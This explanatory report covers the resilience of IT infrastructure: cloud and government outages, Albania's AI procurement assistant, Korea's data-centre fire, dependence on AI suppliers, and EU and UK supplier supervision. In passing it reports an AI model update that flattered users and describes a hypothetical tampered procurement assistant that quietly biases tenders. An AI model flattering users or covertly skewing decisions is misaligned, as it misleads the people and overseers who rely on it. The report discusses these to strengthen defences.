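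| | CrowdStrike, July 2024 | AWS in Virginia, October 2025 | AWS in the Gulf, from March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the customers shared | An update | The region's software | A war zone |
| Backup that failed | Duplicate Windows computers running Falcon | Other zones in the region, for anything that needed DynamoDB | Other zones in the region |
| What kept working | Linux and macOS computers | Servers already running, and data copied to other regions | Services and data copied to other regions |
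| Time to recover | Ten days for about 99% of computers | About 15 hours for most services | More than nine months, with some data lost permanently |

A second cloud region would not have helped a company that ran Falcon on all its Windows computers in both regions, and a few Linux machines would not have helped a bank whose only data centre was on fire. A company that can afford only one extra precaution has to guess which kind of failure is coming. The best first choice is probably an up-to-date copy of its data that it knows how to use and keeps outside the supplier's region, because this also protects against ransomware and is fairly cheap. A copy does not keep a service running, so a hospital or a power station also needs a manual fallback.

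### The outages of November 2026

A run of unrelated failures between 11 and 17 November 2026 raised suspicion of a coordinated attack. The table draws on KSL's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, Protos' *A bad week for critical infrastructure* (2026) and PYMNTS's *Chase, Microsoft and FAA Meltdowns Hand AI Its Big Moment*.

| Began | Service | Effect | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|---|
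| 11 or 12 November | Microsoft 365 | Email and other office tools failed in more than 90 countries and territories, for nearly a day | A defect in a network fix that Microsoft had begun installing in July |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | No departures nationwide for over four hours, and about 12,500 cancelled flights | Replacement of a router |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Delayed payments | A software bug in the bank's own equipment |
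| 17 November | Apple | App Store and other services interrupted | An internal update |
| 17 November | NSA | An internal classified network went offline | Maintenance, including security patches |

United Airlines, the hotel chain Marriott and the payroll software company Workday also had outages. In the week to 16 November, Americans sent nearly 6 million reports to the outage-tracking site Downdetector, the most in any week of the previous year. TechRadar's *Yes, it's been the worst week of major outages for 13 years* (2026) cites an analysis by the researcher Rohit Krishnan, who found that this was probably the worst run of outages since August 2013.

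US officials said they had found no sign that the outages were linked or that hackers had caused them. But T.J. Marlin, who runs the security company Guardrail Technologies, told the Los Angeles Times (*‘It’s not fine’*, 2026) that coincidence was "statistically improbable" and that a common supplier, update or dependency was more likely. Herbert Lin of Stanford University thought a common agent very unlikely but did not rule it out.

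Marlin's argument is weaker than it sounds. If outages this prominent happened at random, once a week on average, a week with six or more would come about once in 32 years. If the average rose to two a week, such a week would come about every 14 months. Nobody has measured the real rates, but the example shows that a fairly modest rise in unrelated failures can produce a cluster like November's with no attacker and no common supplier. The published causes also differ considerably, though most involve a change someone had recently made.

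Hurried security work may be one reason the rate is rising. In October, AI helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many of the world's websites, and the authorities urgently told organisations to install the patches. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did "not come back up" as expected after this patching, and that this had happened at the NSA. The agency's own statement mentioned only scheduled routine maintenance. Both accounts can be true, but Clayton's is the only public evidence connecting any of the November outages to flaws found by AI. Microsoft said that AI and AI agents did not cause its failure, but it did not disclose what the network fix was for.

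Senator Mark Warner nevertheless thought there was good reason to see the disruptions as unintended consequences of making systems safer. If he is right, operators must choose between testing a patch first, which leaves a known flaw open while attackers use AI to exploit it faster, and installing it at once, which risks an outage like the NSA's.

Releasing changes in stages, as CrowdStrike now does, helps with faults that appear immediately. It would probably not have caught the defect at Microsoft, which had no effect from July until an upgrade in November, or the timing error in Virginia, which only an unlikely coincidence could trigger. For such faults, an operator needs to be able to undo a change quickly and keep working in the meantime. Some operators can also gain time to test a patch by disconnecting the vulnerable system from the internet. A water utility whose pumps run on local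 controls can do this fairly easily, but an airline or a bank would cut itself off from its customers.

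## Attacks and outages in government systems

Only the state issues passports and keeps the land register, so citizens cannot switch to another provider when these services fail, as a bank's customers can. Many governments have moved such services online and run them from a few data centres. During an outage, citizens cannot use them unless an office still handles requests on paper.

### The 2022 attack on Albania

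From May 2022, Albania offered most public services only through a website, e-Albania. On 15 July, hackers attacked the government's network, and officials took the site and other systems offline. The FBI and CISA later reported that Iranian state hackers had entered about 14 months earlier through an internet-facing server with a flaw for which Microsoft had released a fix in 2019. The hackers copied officials' emails for about a year, then encrypted files and wiped disks. Microsoft, which helped to investigate, estimated that the attack damaged less than a tenth of the network.

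The likely motive was that Albania shelters members of an exiled Iranian opposition group. Albania broke off diplomatic relations with Iran on 7 September, and within days a second attack disrupted police computers at border crossings.

### What Albania's AI minister decides

AKSHI, the state agency that runs the e-Albania website, added an AI assistant called Diella to the site in January 2025. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama named it minister for public procurement (government purchasing) and promised corruption-free tenders.

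More than a year later, Diella does not appear to decide anything. A month after the appointment, DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) found no evidence that Diella had a real role in decisions. According to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026), the head of the procurement agency said in September 2026 that the project was still in development and officials had only just finished writing its technical specifications.

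Diella's planned role is more modest than its title suggests. DESIblitz reports that it would help officials draft the terms of a tender, set the conditions for bidders and the maximum price, and check bidders' documents. A human expert would sign off on its recommendation at each stage, so in the terms used for control rooms, Diella would advise rather than act.

AKSHI, the Albanian agency that runs the AI minister Diella, built the assistant with Microsoft by further training a version of OpenAI's GPT model. GovInsider's *Using bits and bytes to fight corruption* adds that it uses Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud service for renting out OpenAI's models. AKSHI therefore depends on two American companies for the parts that would be hardest to replace. If the service stopped, e-Albania would lose its chatbot, but officials would carry on with their tenders. The dependence would matter much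 more if procurement staff came to rely on Diella and forgot how to check bids themselves.

It is less clear who could overrule Diella, or who would answer for its mistakes. The presidential decree that approved the cabinet made Rama responsible for the "establishment and functioning" of the virtual minister. DW notes that the constitution requires ministers to be natural persons. ABC Color reports that nobody in particular is legally responsible for Diella's decisions. The decree and ABC Color's report can both be right, since Rama may answer for the system as a whole while a company that Diella wrongly excluded from a tender has no official to hold to account. The opposition Democratic Party has taken the question to the Constitutional Court.

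Prosecutors accuse senior officials at AKSHI, the agency behind Diella, of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes, the kind of abuse that Diella was supposed to end. Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania's Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026) reports 19 suspect tenders with a combined ceiling of about €59 million. The agency's director and her deputy face charges, but nobody has been convicted. Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), and there is no sign that anyone used the assistant to commit fraud. An actor has also sued the government over the use of her face and voice for the avatar.

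In November 2026 Rama announced a second AI system, Gjoni, for a range of procurement processes. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports that he said anyone with concerns would be able to check the process by hand. This is a sensible change from the original promise of an incorruptible machine, because the people who set the software's criteria can still take bribes. At AKSHI those people would have worked for the officials now facing charges.

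### The fire at South Korea's state data centre

South Korea's central government kept much of its computing in buildings it owned. Its National Information Resources Service ran hundreds of government systems from one centre in Daejeon. On the evening of 26 September 2025, a lithium-ion battery there caught fire while workers were replacing the batteries of the backup power supply. Firefighters needed nearly 22 hours to put the fire out, according to The Korea Times (2025).

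The government first counted 647 systems offline, 436 of them for the public and 211 for officials. It later raised the total to 709, which suggests that it had no complete list on the night of the fire. People could not use the main government website or their mobile identity cards, and companies could not use the state's procurement system. The fire also disrupted post office deliveries and online bookings for cremations. It happened just before Chuseok, one of the busiest holidays of the year.

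Four days after the NIRS fire, 91 of the 647 systems were working. The last three of the 709 came back on 29 December, and the government announced full recovery the next day, 95 days after the fire, according to Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*.

Recovery took so long mainly because few systems had a standby server ready to take over. Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025) cites figures obtained by a member of parliament showing that only 28 of the 647 systems had one. None of the 96 systems that the fire destroyed had a standby. The service had sent backups of 352 systems to another site, so most of the data survived, but engineers had to find and set up new machines before they could load it.

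G-Drive, which held the working documents of about 191,000 officials in 74 agencies, had no outside copy, and the fire destroyed everything in it. More than 850 terabytes of files were lost, according to *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way* (Jennings-Trace, 2025). The stated reason for having no backup was that the storage was too large and too slow to copy elsewhere. But 850 terabytes is about 4.5 gigabytes per official and would fit on 43 hard disks of 20 terabytes each. Keeping such a copy up to date would cost more than buying the disks, but a national government could afford it.

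According to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026), auditors found that the contractor had passed the battery work through another company to two unlicensed firms, which worked without safety measures. They also found that the centre had turned down a request for a fire safety inspection.

The disease control agency coped better than most. It lost the system that hospitals and laboratories use to report infectious diseases, and did not get it back until 28 October. It told doctors to phone in the most dangerous diseases, such as avian influenza, on an existing hotline. Within a day it built simple online forms on a commercial cloud service, which local health centres filled in from faxes and phone calls. The forms held a few essential facts about each case, which was enough to keep watch for an outbreak. They recorded 3,913 cases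 of 21 diseases. The restored system later showed 4,098 for the same period, partly because of laboratory results that arrived afterwards.

The state owned the Daejeon centre and no private supplier had failed, but the common-mode failure was as bad as any at a cloud company because hundreds of agencies with little else in common shared one building. In the ten-region model, public ownership would make a difference only if it made the shared operator fail less often or recover faster.

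The government has since drawn up rules that would address much of this. Kim's *국정자원 대전센터 2030년 폐쇄…정부 정보시스템 재해복구체계 전면 강화* describes these measures, which the interior ministry announced in October 2026. The ministry has sorted about 15,000 public systems into four grades by their effect on daily life, whereas the old grades were based mainly on the number of users.

| Grade | Longest permitted outage |
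|---|---|
| A1 | 1 hour |
| A2 | 3 to 12 hours |
| A3 | 1 to 5 days |
| A4 | 3 weeks |

Each of the 76 systems in the top grade must have a working duplicate in a separate data centre. Agencies must switch their A1 and A2 systems to the standby once a year, which is the requirement most likely to expose a backup that is documented but doesn't work. The ministry also inspected 1,459 computing facilities and found 56 that had not properly separated lithium batteries from other equipment.

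Most of these are still only planned. Thirteen core systems, including resident registration, should have duplicates by mid-2027. The most important systems at the state's centres in Gwangju and Daegu may have to wait until 2030, when the Daejeon centre is due to close.

### Intrusions into US agencies

On 4 December 2026 The New York Times reported that hackers linked to China were suspected of using ARTEX, the AI attack tool the FBI had warned about in November, to break into systems of several American agencies. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* collects this and earlier reports, which rely largely on unnamed officials.

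| Claim | Basis | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers entered an unclassified CIA system for analysing public information | A US official, who said that no classified information was involved and the problem was over | The CIA declined to comment |
| Hackers entered the FBI's National Crime Information Center and systems at the Agriculture Department | US officials | What the hackers saw or took |
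| They used ARTEX for the FBI and Agriculture intrusions | US officials | The FBI's alert on ARTEX mentions no such link |
| They were working for China, or linked to it | Suspicion among US officials | No agency has confirmed it, and China denies it |

Even if confirmed, the use of ARTEX would be weak evidence of who the hackers were. A Chinese engineer wrote the tool, but he released it for free, and by early November researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels open to the internet. Microsoft has reported that a group aligned with China used ARTEX against hundreds of organisations. This makes the suspicion more plausible but does not show that the same group attacked the agencies. Officials may have better evidence, such as servers that the hackers had used before, but they have not published any. The French government's case against Iran over the supermarket freezers is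 much easier to assess.

It is also uncertain whether anyone singled these agencies out. Specialists thought it unusual for so many intrusions to come at once, according to Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex*. But ARTEX floods its targets with attempts to exploit known flaws they have not yet repaired. A hacker who pointed it at every federal agency would get into whichever ones were slow to install updates, and the result would look like a coordinated campaign.

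No public service is known to have stopped. President Trump played the matter down, telling Fox News that "we spy on China, they spy on us". That is a reasonable description of the CIA intrusion if the hackers only read an unclassified system. The FBI database is more sensitive because police forces across the country use it to share warrants and check people's backgrounds, and they act on what they find in it.

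### Have governments become tenants?

The American intrusions were into the government's own systems, as far as anyone has reported, but governments also rent systems. Meheer Commuri, a politics student at Cambridge, argues in *The State as Tenant* (2026), an essay for a university prize on risk, that governments which run on commercial clouds are "leasing state capacity from private firms". These governments cannot inspect or repair the systems they rent, and can use them only as long as the provider is willing and able to supply them. Switching providers also gets harder every year, as staff and software adapt to one provider's tools.

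His main figure is that Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 63% of the world's cloud market, up from about 58% in 2020. His main example is the failure of Amazon's Virginia region in October 2025, which he says made the British tax authority's online portal unavailable for 15 hours, stopped payments at Lloyds Banking Group and delayed settlement at the London Stock Exchange. He dates the failure to 25 October, but Amazon dates it to the night of the 19th and the following day. Amazon's whole disruption lasted roughly 15 hours, so the portal may have been down for less.

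The market share covers every customer in the world, so it is a poor measure of governments' dependence on a provider. Commuri therefore proposes an index for comparing countries, which multiplies three numbers between 0 and 1. *D* is the share of a state's essential functions that run on commercial clouds, *C* is the largest provider's share of the government's cloud use, and *L* is the difficulty of moving away. For Britain he estimates 0.65 × 0.55 × 0.75, or 0.27. The first two numbers together imply that roughly a third of Britain's essential functions depend on one company. Denmark, which is often praised for its digital government, scores 0.38, and India, which built its own government cloud, scores 0.06. Commuri estimated the scores from public documents and calls them indicative.

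South Korea is not among Commuri's six countries, but the outage in Daejeon shows a weakness in his index. The systems there ran in a state building, so *D* was close to zero and the index would have been too, which Commuri classes as resilient. Some of the systems were then offline for about three months. The index measures dependence on companies, but the danger in Daejeon was dependence on a single site. The index would work better if *D* counted every function that shares a site or supplier with many others, whoever owns it.

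Governments' record in running their own systems is also the best evidence against the tenant argument. Asia Business Daily's *Board of Audit and Inspection Releases Findings on 2023 National Communications Network* reports that faulty network equipment took down 189 Korean state systems in November 2023, two years before the fire, and that staff did not notice a warning about the equipment for seven hours. Korean auditors also hired hackers to test seven public systems that hold large amounts of personal data, and the hackers got into all seven. In one, they could reach the resident registration numbers of almost the whole population, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hackers breach all tested public-sector systems in Korean audit board's simulated cyberattack*. Albania's agency left a known security flaw unfixed for two years.

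Amazon recovered in 15 hours in Virginia, compared with 95 days in Daejeon, partly because it had lost no equipment. The drone strikes in the Gulf are a closer match to the Daejeon case. Amazon's recovery there has taken even longer than Daejeon's, but customers who had paid for a copy in another region kept working. Korean agencies depended on the state to provide standby servers, and it had not done so for 619 of the 647 systems. Private clouds probably protect most governments better against fires and faults, if those governments pay for a copy in a second region.

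South Korea's government plans to keep classified data in state centres and move sensitive and open data to private clouds, according to Money Today's *행안부, 국정자원 혁신 착수…AI 정부 인프라 전환 본격화* (2026). The first 50 systems to move are mostly agency websites and simple information pages. Seoul Shinmun's *또 먹통될라…행정·공공 전산망 50개, 민간 클라우드로 옮긴다* (2026) reports that the interior ministry chose them because they could move quickly. Losing these systems would do little harm, so the move will not much reduce the danger from attacks and outages until more important systems follow. The ministry is planning the move with Korean companies such as Naver and NHN Cloud, so the government may come to rely on private clouds without relying on foreign companies.

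The tenant argument is stronger about deliberate pressure than about reliability. A second region from the same provider can keep a service running after a fire, but it gives no protection if the company raises its prices or a foreign government orders it to stop serving a customer. Commuri proposes "bounded sovereignty", in which a state keeps its own computing for the functions that matter most and requires other important services to be able to move between providers. On his numbers, Britain could lower its score from 0.27 to 0.18 without leaving any provider, by cutting the difficulty of moving from 0.75 to 0.5. The cheapest way to measure that difficulty is to move one service as an exercise and time it, much as South Korea will now do with its standby systems.

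### Why altered records are harder to put right

Citizens notice an outage within minutes and complain, but an altered record looks like any other, and the person it concerns may not see it for years. Someone who benefits from the change, such as a suspect whose warrant has disappeared, has no reason to report it. Nobody has reported that the intruders changed anything in the FBI's database, but an official statement that the system is working again would not show that the records are unaltered.

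Checking a register for false entries is laborious. If an intruder altered 1,000 records in a register of 10 million people, officials who compared 1,000 randomly chosen records with the original documents would have only about a 10% chance of finding a false entry. They would have to check about 30,000 for a 95% chance, and after finding one they still would not know where the others were.

Backups help less against tampering than they do after a fire. The twin systems that South Korea is building copy each change as it happens, so a false entry would reach the standby almost at once. Older backups may hold the correct version, but restoring one erases every genuine change made since. If a register takes 20,000 genuine changes a day and an official discovers the tampering after 90 days, restoring a backup from before the tampering would erase 1.8 million genuine changes. Officials therefore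 have to repair the register entry by entry, using a log of who changed what. Intruders may erase such logs, as they did in Poland.

Even a perfect repair of a system does not undo what people did before it was fixed. Police may have arrested the wrong person, or a ministry may have signed a road contract and paid for half the work.

When a government uses AI to help make decisions, an intruder could alter those decisions too. Suppose someone tampered with an assistant like the one planned for Albania, by any of the methods that could mislead an AI in a control room, so that it was slightly stricter about the documents of one company's rivals. Suppose this raised the company's chance of winning a tender from one in five to one in three. After 15 tenders it would have won about five instead of three. An honest company with a one-in-five chance wins five or more out of 15 about 16% of the time,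 so an auditor could not tell tampering from luck. After 100 tenders, the company would have about 33 wins instead of 20, too many to attribute to luck, but the money would already have been spent. The expert who signs off on each recommendation sees one tender at a time and would probably find nothing wrong.

Corrupt officials can rig tenders without AI, and prosecutors say they did at AKSHI. But someone who tampered with one AI assistant could rig every tender it handles without bribing anyone who might later reveal it.

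Some defences are fairly cheap. An agency can send each change-log entry to a separate body as it is made, so that an intruder would have to break into both organisations' systems to hide a change. It can notify people whenever someone edits their record. It can also keep a second, independent record of the most important facts. Korea's disease agency had kept one by accident, and when its main system came back, it compared the two sets of figures disease by disease and found that they largely agreed.

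Rama has also promised that losing bidders may check the process by hand, and they have a strong motive to do so. To find this kind of tampering, though, they would need to see the assistant's assessments of their competitors as well as their own, across many tenders. Companies may object to showing rivals their documents, and a tender with only one bid has no losing bidder to check it.

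## Reliance on a few AI model suppliers, and the rules for it

Like Albania's AI assistant, banks and control rooms that buy AI usually rely on a chain of companies, with few competitors at each link. Financial regulators in the EU and Britain can now supervise such suppliers directly. By early December 2026 the EU had chosen 19 companies for supervision and Britain nine, and no specialist AI developer was among them.

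### Chips, clouds and models

AI reaches a customer through three layers of suppliers. Chip makers supply the specialised chips that do the calculations, cloud companies rent out data centres full of these chips, and developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell access to the models that run there. The customer's software usually uses the model over the internet through an API, a standard connection between programs.

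Nvidia supplies the vast majority of advanced AI chips, and only a few factories can make them, according to Rakotoarimanga. If the supply of chips failed, users would be affected slowly, because the chips already in data centres would keep working. The failure would mainly delay repairs and growth. If a cloud company or a model developer fails, its customers can lose the service within minutes.

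Finance looks even more concentrated than the cloud market as a whole, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about 60%. In 2026 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms, surveyed 196 British firms. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that the three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of the supplier relationships that firms listed. The three largest sellers of access to models accounted for 54%. Each relationship counts equally in these figures, whether it supports a bank's core system or a small experiment.

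Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, an international survey, found that 76% of financial companies used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's, 35% Anthropic's and 15% those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. These percentages add up to 183, so the average company used models from almost two of these developers. Suppliers' shares also change over time. OpenAI's share of the AI uses that the world's largest banks have disclosed fell from about half to about a third by the end of 2025, according to Banking Exchange's *Banks Reduce Reliance on OpenAI Models, Analysis Reveals*.

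Models therefore look like the layer where a customer can most easily find an alternative. But rival models may run in the same few companies' data centres, so a bank with two model suppliers may still depend on one cloud provider. *The AI Resilience Gap* describes this infrastructure as more concentrated than the supply of models.

### How one supplier can fail its users

An AI service can go down even when the AI company's own systems are working, as ChatGPT did when Cloudflare failed in November 2025. A-Team Insight reports that the outage also took down online brokers and trading platforms, and that Cloudflare had another, shorter outage within three weeks. In October 2026 a Google Cloud outage disrupted several European financial firms for hours, according to CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*. Walker's *Third parties cause third of ICT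 failures, Dora report shows* (2026) reports that outside suppliers caused a third of the computer failures in the first annual report under the EU's rules for finance.

A flawed update is harder to notice than an outage because the service stays online. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it made the model flatter its users. That September Anthropic disclosed that three bugs had made some of Claude's answers worse over several weeks. *The AI Resilience Gap* calls such failures silent degradation. The model still answers on time and in the right format, so a monitor that only checks whether the service is running won't detect the problem.

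Suppose a bank's AI makes 10,000 decisions a day and gets 2% of them wrong. If an update raises this to 3%, the AI will make 100 more mistakes a day. Staff who check 100 decisions a day will need about eight days to tell the change from ordinary variation, after about 800 extra mistakes. Many firms would take longer to notice, since the British survey found that firms check AI systems more carefully before launch than afterwards.

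A supplier also holds information about many customers, so one breach can expose them all. In November 2025 OpenAI told its business customers that hackers had taken some users' names and email addresses from Mixpanel, an analytics company it used. The hackers did not get conversations or passwords. Names and email addresses can still help attackers deceive staff, which is how hackers got into Binance.

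Customers of the same model can also make the same mistake at the same time. *The Invisible Backbone*, a paper from the American advocacy group ARI, warns that a weakness in one model can spread into the software that other companies build on it. The best evidence for shared errors comes from experiments, such as the forecasting tests in which rival companies' models were often wrong about the same questions. Shared errors in real use would be hard to spot because each company sees only its own mistakes.

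### Withdrawal for political, legal or safety reasons

Chi Onwurah, who chairs the British parliament's science and technology committee, said in October 2026 that recent White House decisions had blocked Anthropic and OpenAI from sharing tools with Britain, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's reliance on US cloud giants alarms its politicians* (2026). Her wording suggests that the decisions held back new tools rather than cutting off ones that British organisations were already using. The difference matters because withholding a new tool can't halt work at a hospital that never had it.

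Onwurah also said that the Cloud Act, an American law, gives Washington a "kill switch" over British public services. The Act mainly lets American authorities demand data from American companies, wherever they store it. An order to cut off a customer would more probably be based on sanctions or export controls, but it would still stop British services.

The US Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 shows how hard it can be to leave a supplier by choice. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic would not drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, but he gave the department six months to phase them out. Five days later *The Washington Post* reported that Claude was central to the American campaign in Iran. ARI cites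 that report as evidence of how much the armed forces rely on AI. Although the government ended the relationship, a military unit that had built its work around Claude faced much the same problem as if Anthropic had ended it.

Developers might also withdraw a model because it is dangerous. In October 2026, representatives of OpenAI and Anthropic told British MPs that they would act if the security services or the AI Security Institute warned them that a model was dangerous. Anthropic said it would withdraw the model if the evidence was convincing. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports that both companies also said they do not always control models that other companies host. Customers who use a model through a cloud company might therefore keep access for longer, though this may not be an advantage if the model is dangerous.

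### What switching requires

*The AI Resilience Gap* recommends that a firm sort its AI tools by how it would cope without them. Some tools have a ready substitute from another supplier, and others could be replaced by going back to staff or simpler software. The most dangerous tools have no fallback, so if one fails, the service stops. A bank can create such a tool without noticing, for example by switching from fixed rules for spotting suspicious payments to an AI model and then scrapping the rules.

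Connecting to another developer's model is usually the quick part of a switch, especially if the firm's software doesn't depend on any one developer's special features. The rest takes longer, so a firm that starts only when its supplier fails is too late. Staff have to rewrite instructions tuned to the old model, agree a contract, get approval to send customers' data to a new company, and test the new model on their own work. To be 95% sure that it makes serious mistakes in fewer than 1% of cases, they need about 300 test cases without a serious mistake, or about 3,000 to be as sure that the rate is below 0.1%.

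The other suppliers also need enough spare capacity to take on a failed supplier's customers. If a developer with 30% of the market failed and its customers moved to its rivals in proportion to each rival's size, the rivals would suddenly need 43% more capacity. Grid operators have to keep a margin of this kind under the N-1 rule, but AI companies have no equivalent duty.

Few firms seem ready to switch. Respondents to the British survey rated many of their cloud relationships as both highly critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested an exit plan. By contrast, Form3, a British payments company, says it runs its service on several clouds at once so that payments keep moving if one fails, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*.

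Most firms could probably still manage without AI for a few days. In the British survey, 80% of respondents used AI agents, but only 2% gave them broad autonomy, and people usually made the final decisions. This fallback depends on keeping those people. *The AI Resilience Gap* describes a firm whose AI assistant answers customers and whose contact centre could take over. Each cut to the contact centre saves money and causes no apparent problem until the assistant fails.

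### Downloadable models as a reserve

Some developers publish models that anyone can download and run. In December 2026 the best of these were a few months behind the best closed models, which customers can use only through the developer or a company it has licensed. This gap matters little for a backup model, because an operator who was satisfied with the best closed model in late summer could probably do the same work in December with a downloaded one, though the gap varies by task.

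Nobody can withdraw a copy of a model that an operator has already downloaded, and the copy changes only when the operator changes it. This protects the operator against withdrawal for political reasons and against a supplier's flawed updates. If the copy runs on the operator's own machines, it also works through a cloud outage, like EPRI's assistant for control-room alarms.

The machines are the main cost. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned, fills a terabyte of memory at one byte per parameter. Storing it would take at least six chips with 192 gigabytes each, and running it would take additional memory. A utility could rent the chips in an emergency, but it would compete with everyone else who had lost the same supplier. A small model on a single server is more realistic for a waterworks, and may be good enough to summarise alarms.

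The operator also takes on work that a developer normally does, such as testing the model and repairing security flaws in the software around it. Attackers can download the same model and spend as long as they like searching for inputs that mislead it. Some governments may object to a Chinese model, such as DeepSeek's, in a control room. Running the model offline stops it from sending data out, but it may still have hidden behaviour that it learned in training.

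| Failure | A second closed model | A downloaded model on the operator's own machines | Staff working by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage at the developer | Works, unless both models need the same cloud | Works | Works, but slowly |
| Flawed update | Works once somebody notices the fault | Works once somebody notices the fault | Works once somebody notices the fault |
| Breach | Limits new leaks but can't recover stolen data | Limits new leaks but can't recover stolen data | Limits new leaks but can't recover stolen data |
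| Shared error | Weak, because models make similar mistakes | Weak, for the same reason | Works if staff have other sources |
| Political withdrawal | Works if the second supplier is outside the same government's reach | Works | Works |

Together, a downloaded model and trained staff cover most of these failures. A second closed model is easier to keep ready and is probably the better choice for a firm mainly worried about outages.

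### How the EU supervises suppliers

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU since January 2025. Firms must manage their technology risks, report serious incidents and test their systems. They must also keep a register of their contracts for digital services, including those that support no critical function, according to Libnanews' *Banks*.

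Supervision of a supplier starts from these registers, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). The EU's authorities for banking, insurance and securities consider how many firms use a supplier, how important those firms and the functions it supports are, and how hard it would be to replace. They notify suppliers they consider critical, which can object before the final decision. In November 2025 they designated 19 suppliers as critical, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

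One of the three authorities then becomes the supplier's lead overseer. It can demand information, carry out inspections and recommend changes. Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025) lists incident reporting, subcontracting and security among the things it can assess. If a supplier withholds information or obstructs an inspection, the overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. For a company with an annual turnover of €100 billion, that is about €2.7 million a day, or about €500 million over six months.

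The penalty does not apply to a supplier that rejects a recommendation. As a last resort, national regulators can tell banks to suspend their use of that supplier. This threat is hard to believe when the supplier is a large cloud company, because the banks would suffer first. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that risk managers also think the EU's control over American cloud companies could still be limited, although its list includes some of their European subsidiaries.

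No specialist AI developer was on the list when regulators met in Paris on 2 December 2026. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said AI companies were interested in joining and were likely to meet the criteria in future, but he gave no timetable. Patricia Dunne of Ireland's central bank expected an AI firm on the list "sooner rather than later". Supervision might help AI companies sell to cautious banks, which could explain their interest.

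Many banks use a model through another company's software. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) points out that banks must consider their dependence on the model's developer even then. If banks' registers list only the software company, regulators may underestimate how much of finance depends on the developer.

### Britain's critical third parties

Under Britain's Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, the Treasury can designate a supplier if a disruption there could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. It first consults the supplier and three regulators: the Bank of England, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of banks. HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* names the first four, whose supervision began on 13 July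 2026: the British or European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. The Treasury has since added five more: BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3.

British regulators can make and enforce binding rules for these suppliers, whereas the EU's overseer can only recommend changes. Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* lists the suppliers' main duties as testing how they would cope with set scenarios, assessing themselves, and reporting incidents in stages to the regulators and affected firms. The regulators can also order a review by outside experts.

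Specialist model developers are absent here too, although Microsoft and Google both sell access to models. Supervision covers only the services that matter to the whole financial system, and the Treasury's announcement does not list those services. An AI model that a bank rents from one of these companies may or may not be covered.

Under both regimes, financial firms remain responsible for the risks they take with suppliers. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* adds that designating a supplier as critical is not the same as authorising it, so a bank cannot treat designation as a guarantee. In January 2026 the EU and British authorities agreed to cooperate on supervising suppliers that serve both markets.

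### What the rules leave out

The largest gap in these rules is that they cover only finance. A water utility that uses the same cloud region as a bank will benefit if the supplier makes that region more resilient for the bank. But the rules don't require the supplier to report incidents to the utility, or anyone to consider the utility when deciding which suppliers are critical. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would give regulators of services such as energy, water and transport a similar power to designate critical suppliers.

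Another gap is that firms' recovery targets usually limit only downtime, so a model that stays online while its answers get worse doesn't breach them. *The AI Resilience Gap* proposes that firms also decide in advance how inaccurate a model may become before they switch to the fallback, and test it regularly on questions with known answers. The EU's AI Act covers accuracy, but it mainly addresses whether a system is safe and fair, and a fair system can still have no replacement.

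Regulators have begun to respond to this gap. The FCA has said its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). The FCA is not asking for new powers over AI. MPs have accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait and see" approach. Breeden (2026) rejected that accusation on the Bank's behalf in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*.

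Making banks responsible for AI systems also works badly when they cannot see how those systems work. In the British survey, 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding of the AI systems they had built themselves, but only 24% did so for systems they had bought. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, argue that regulation should therefore reach the developers and the companies that adapt their models, in proportion to what each knows and controls. They acknowledge that this is difficult because a developer often does not know what its customers will use a model for.

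Neither regime can protect a bank from a foreign government that orders a supplier to stop serving it.

### Proposals to go further

The cheapest proposal is to require operators of essential services to test their fallbacks. *The AI Resilience Gap* argues that a fallback that exists only on paper is worthless, and that staff need to practise working without the AI. South Korea's plan to switch its most important systems to their standbys every year could be a template. An operator could run one ordinary day each year on its second AI model, and another by hand.

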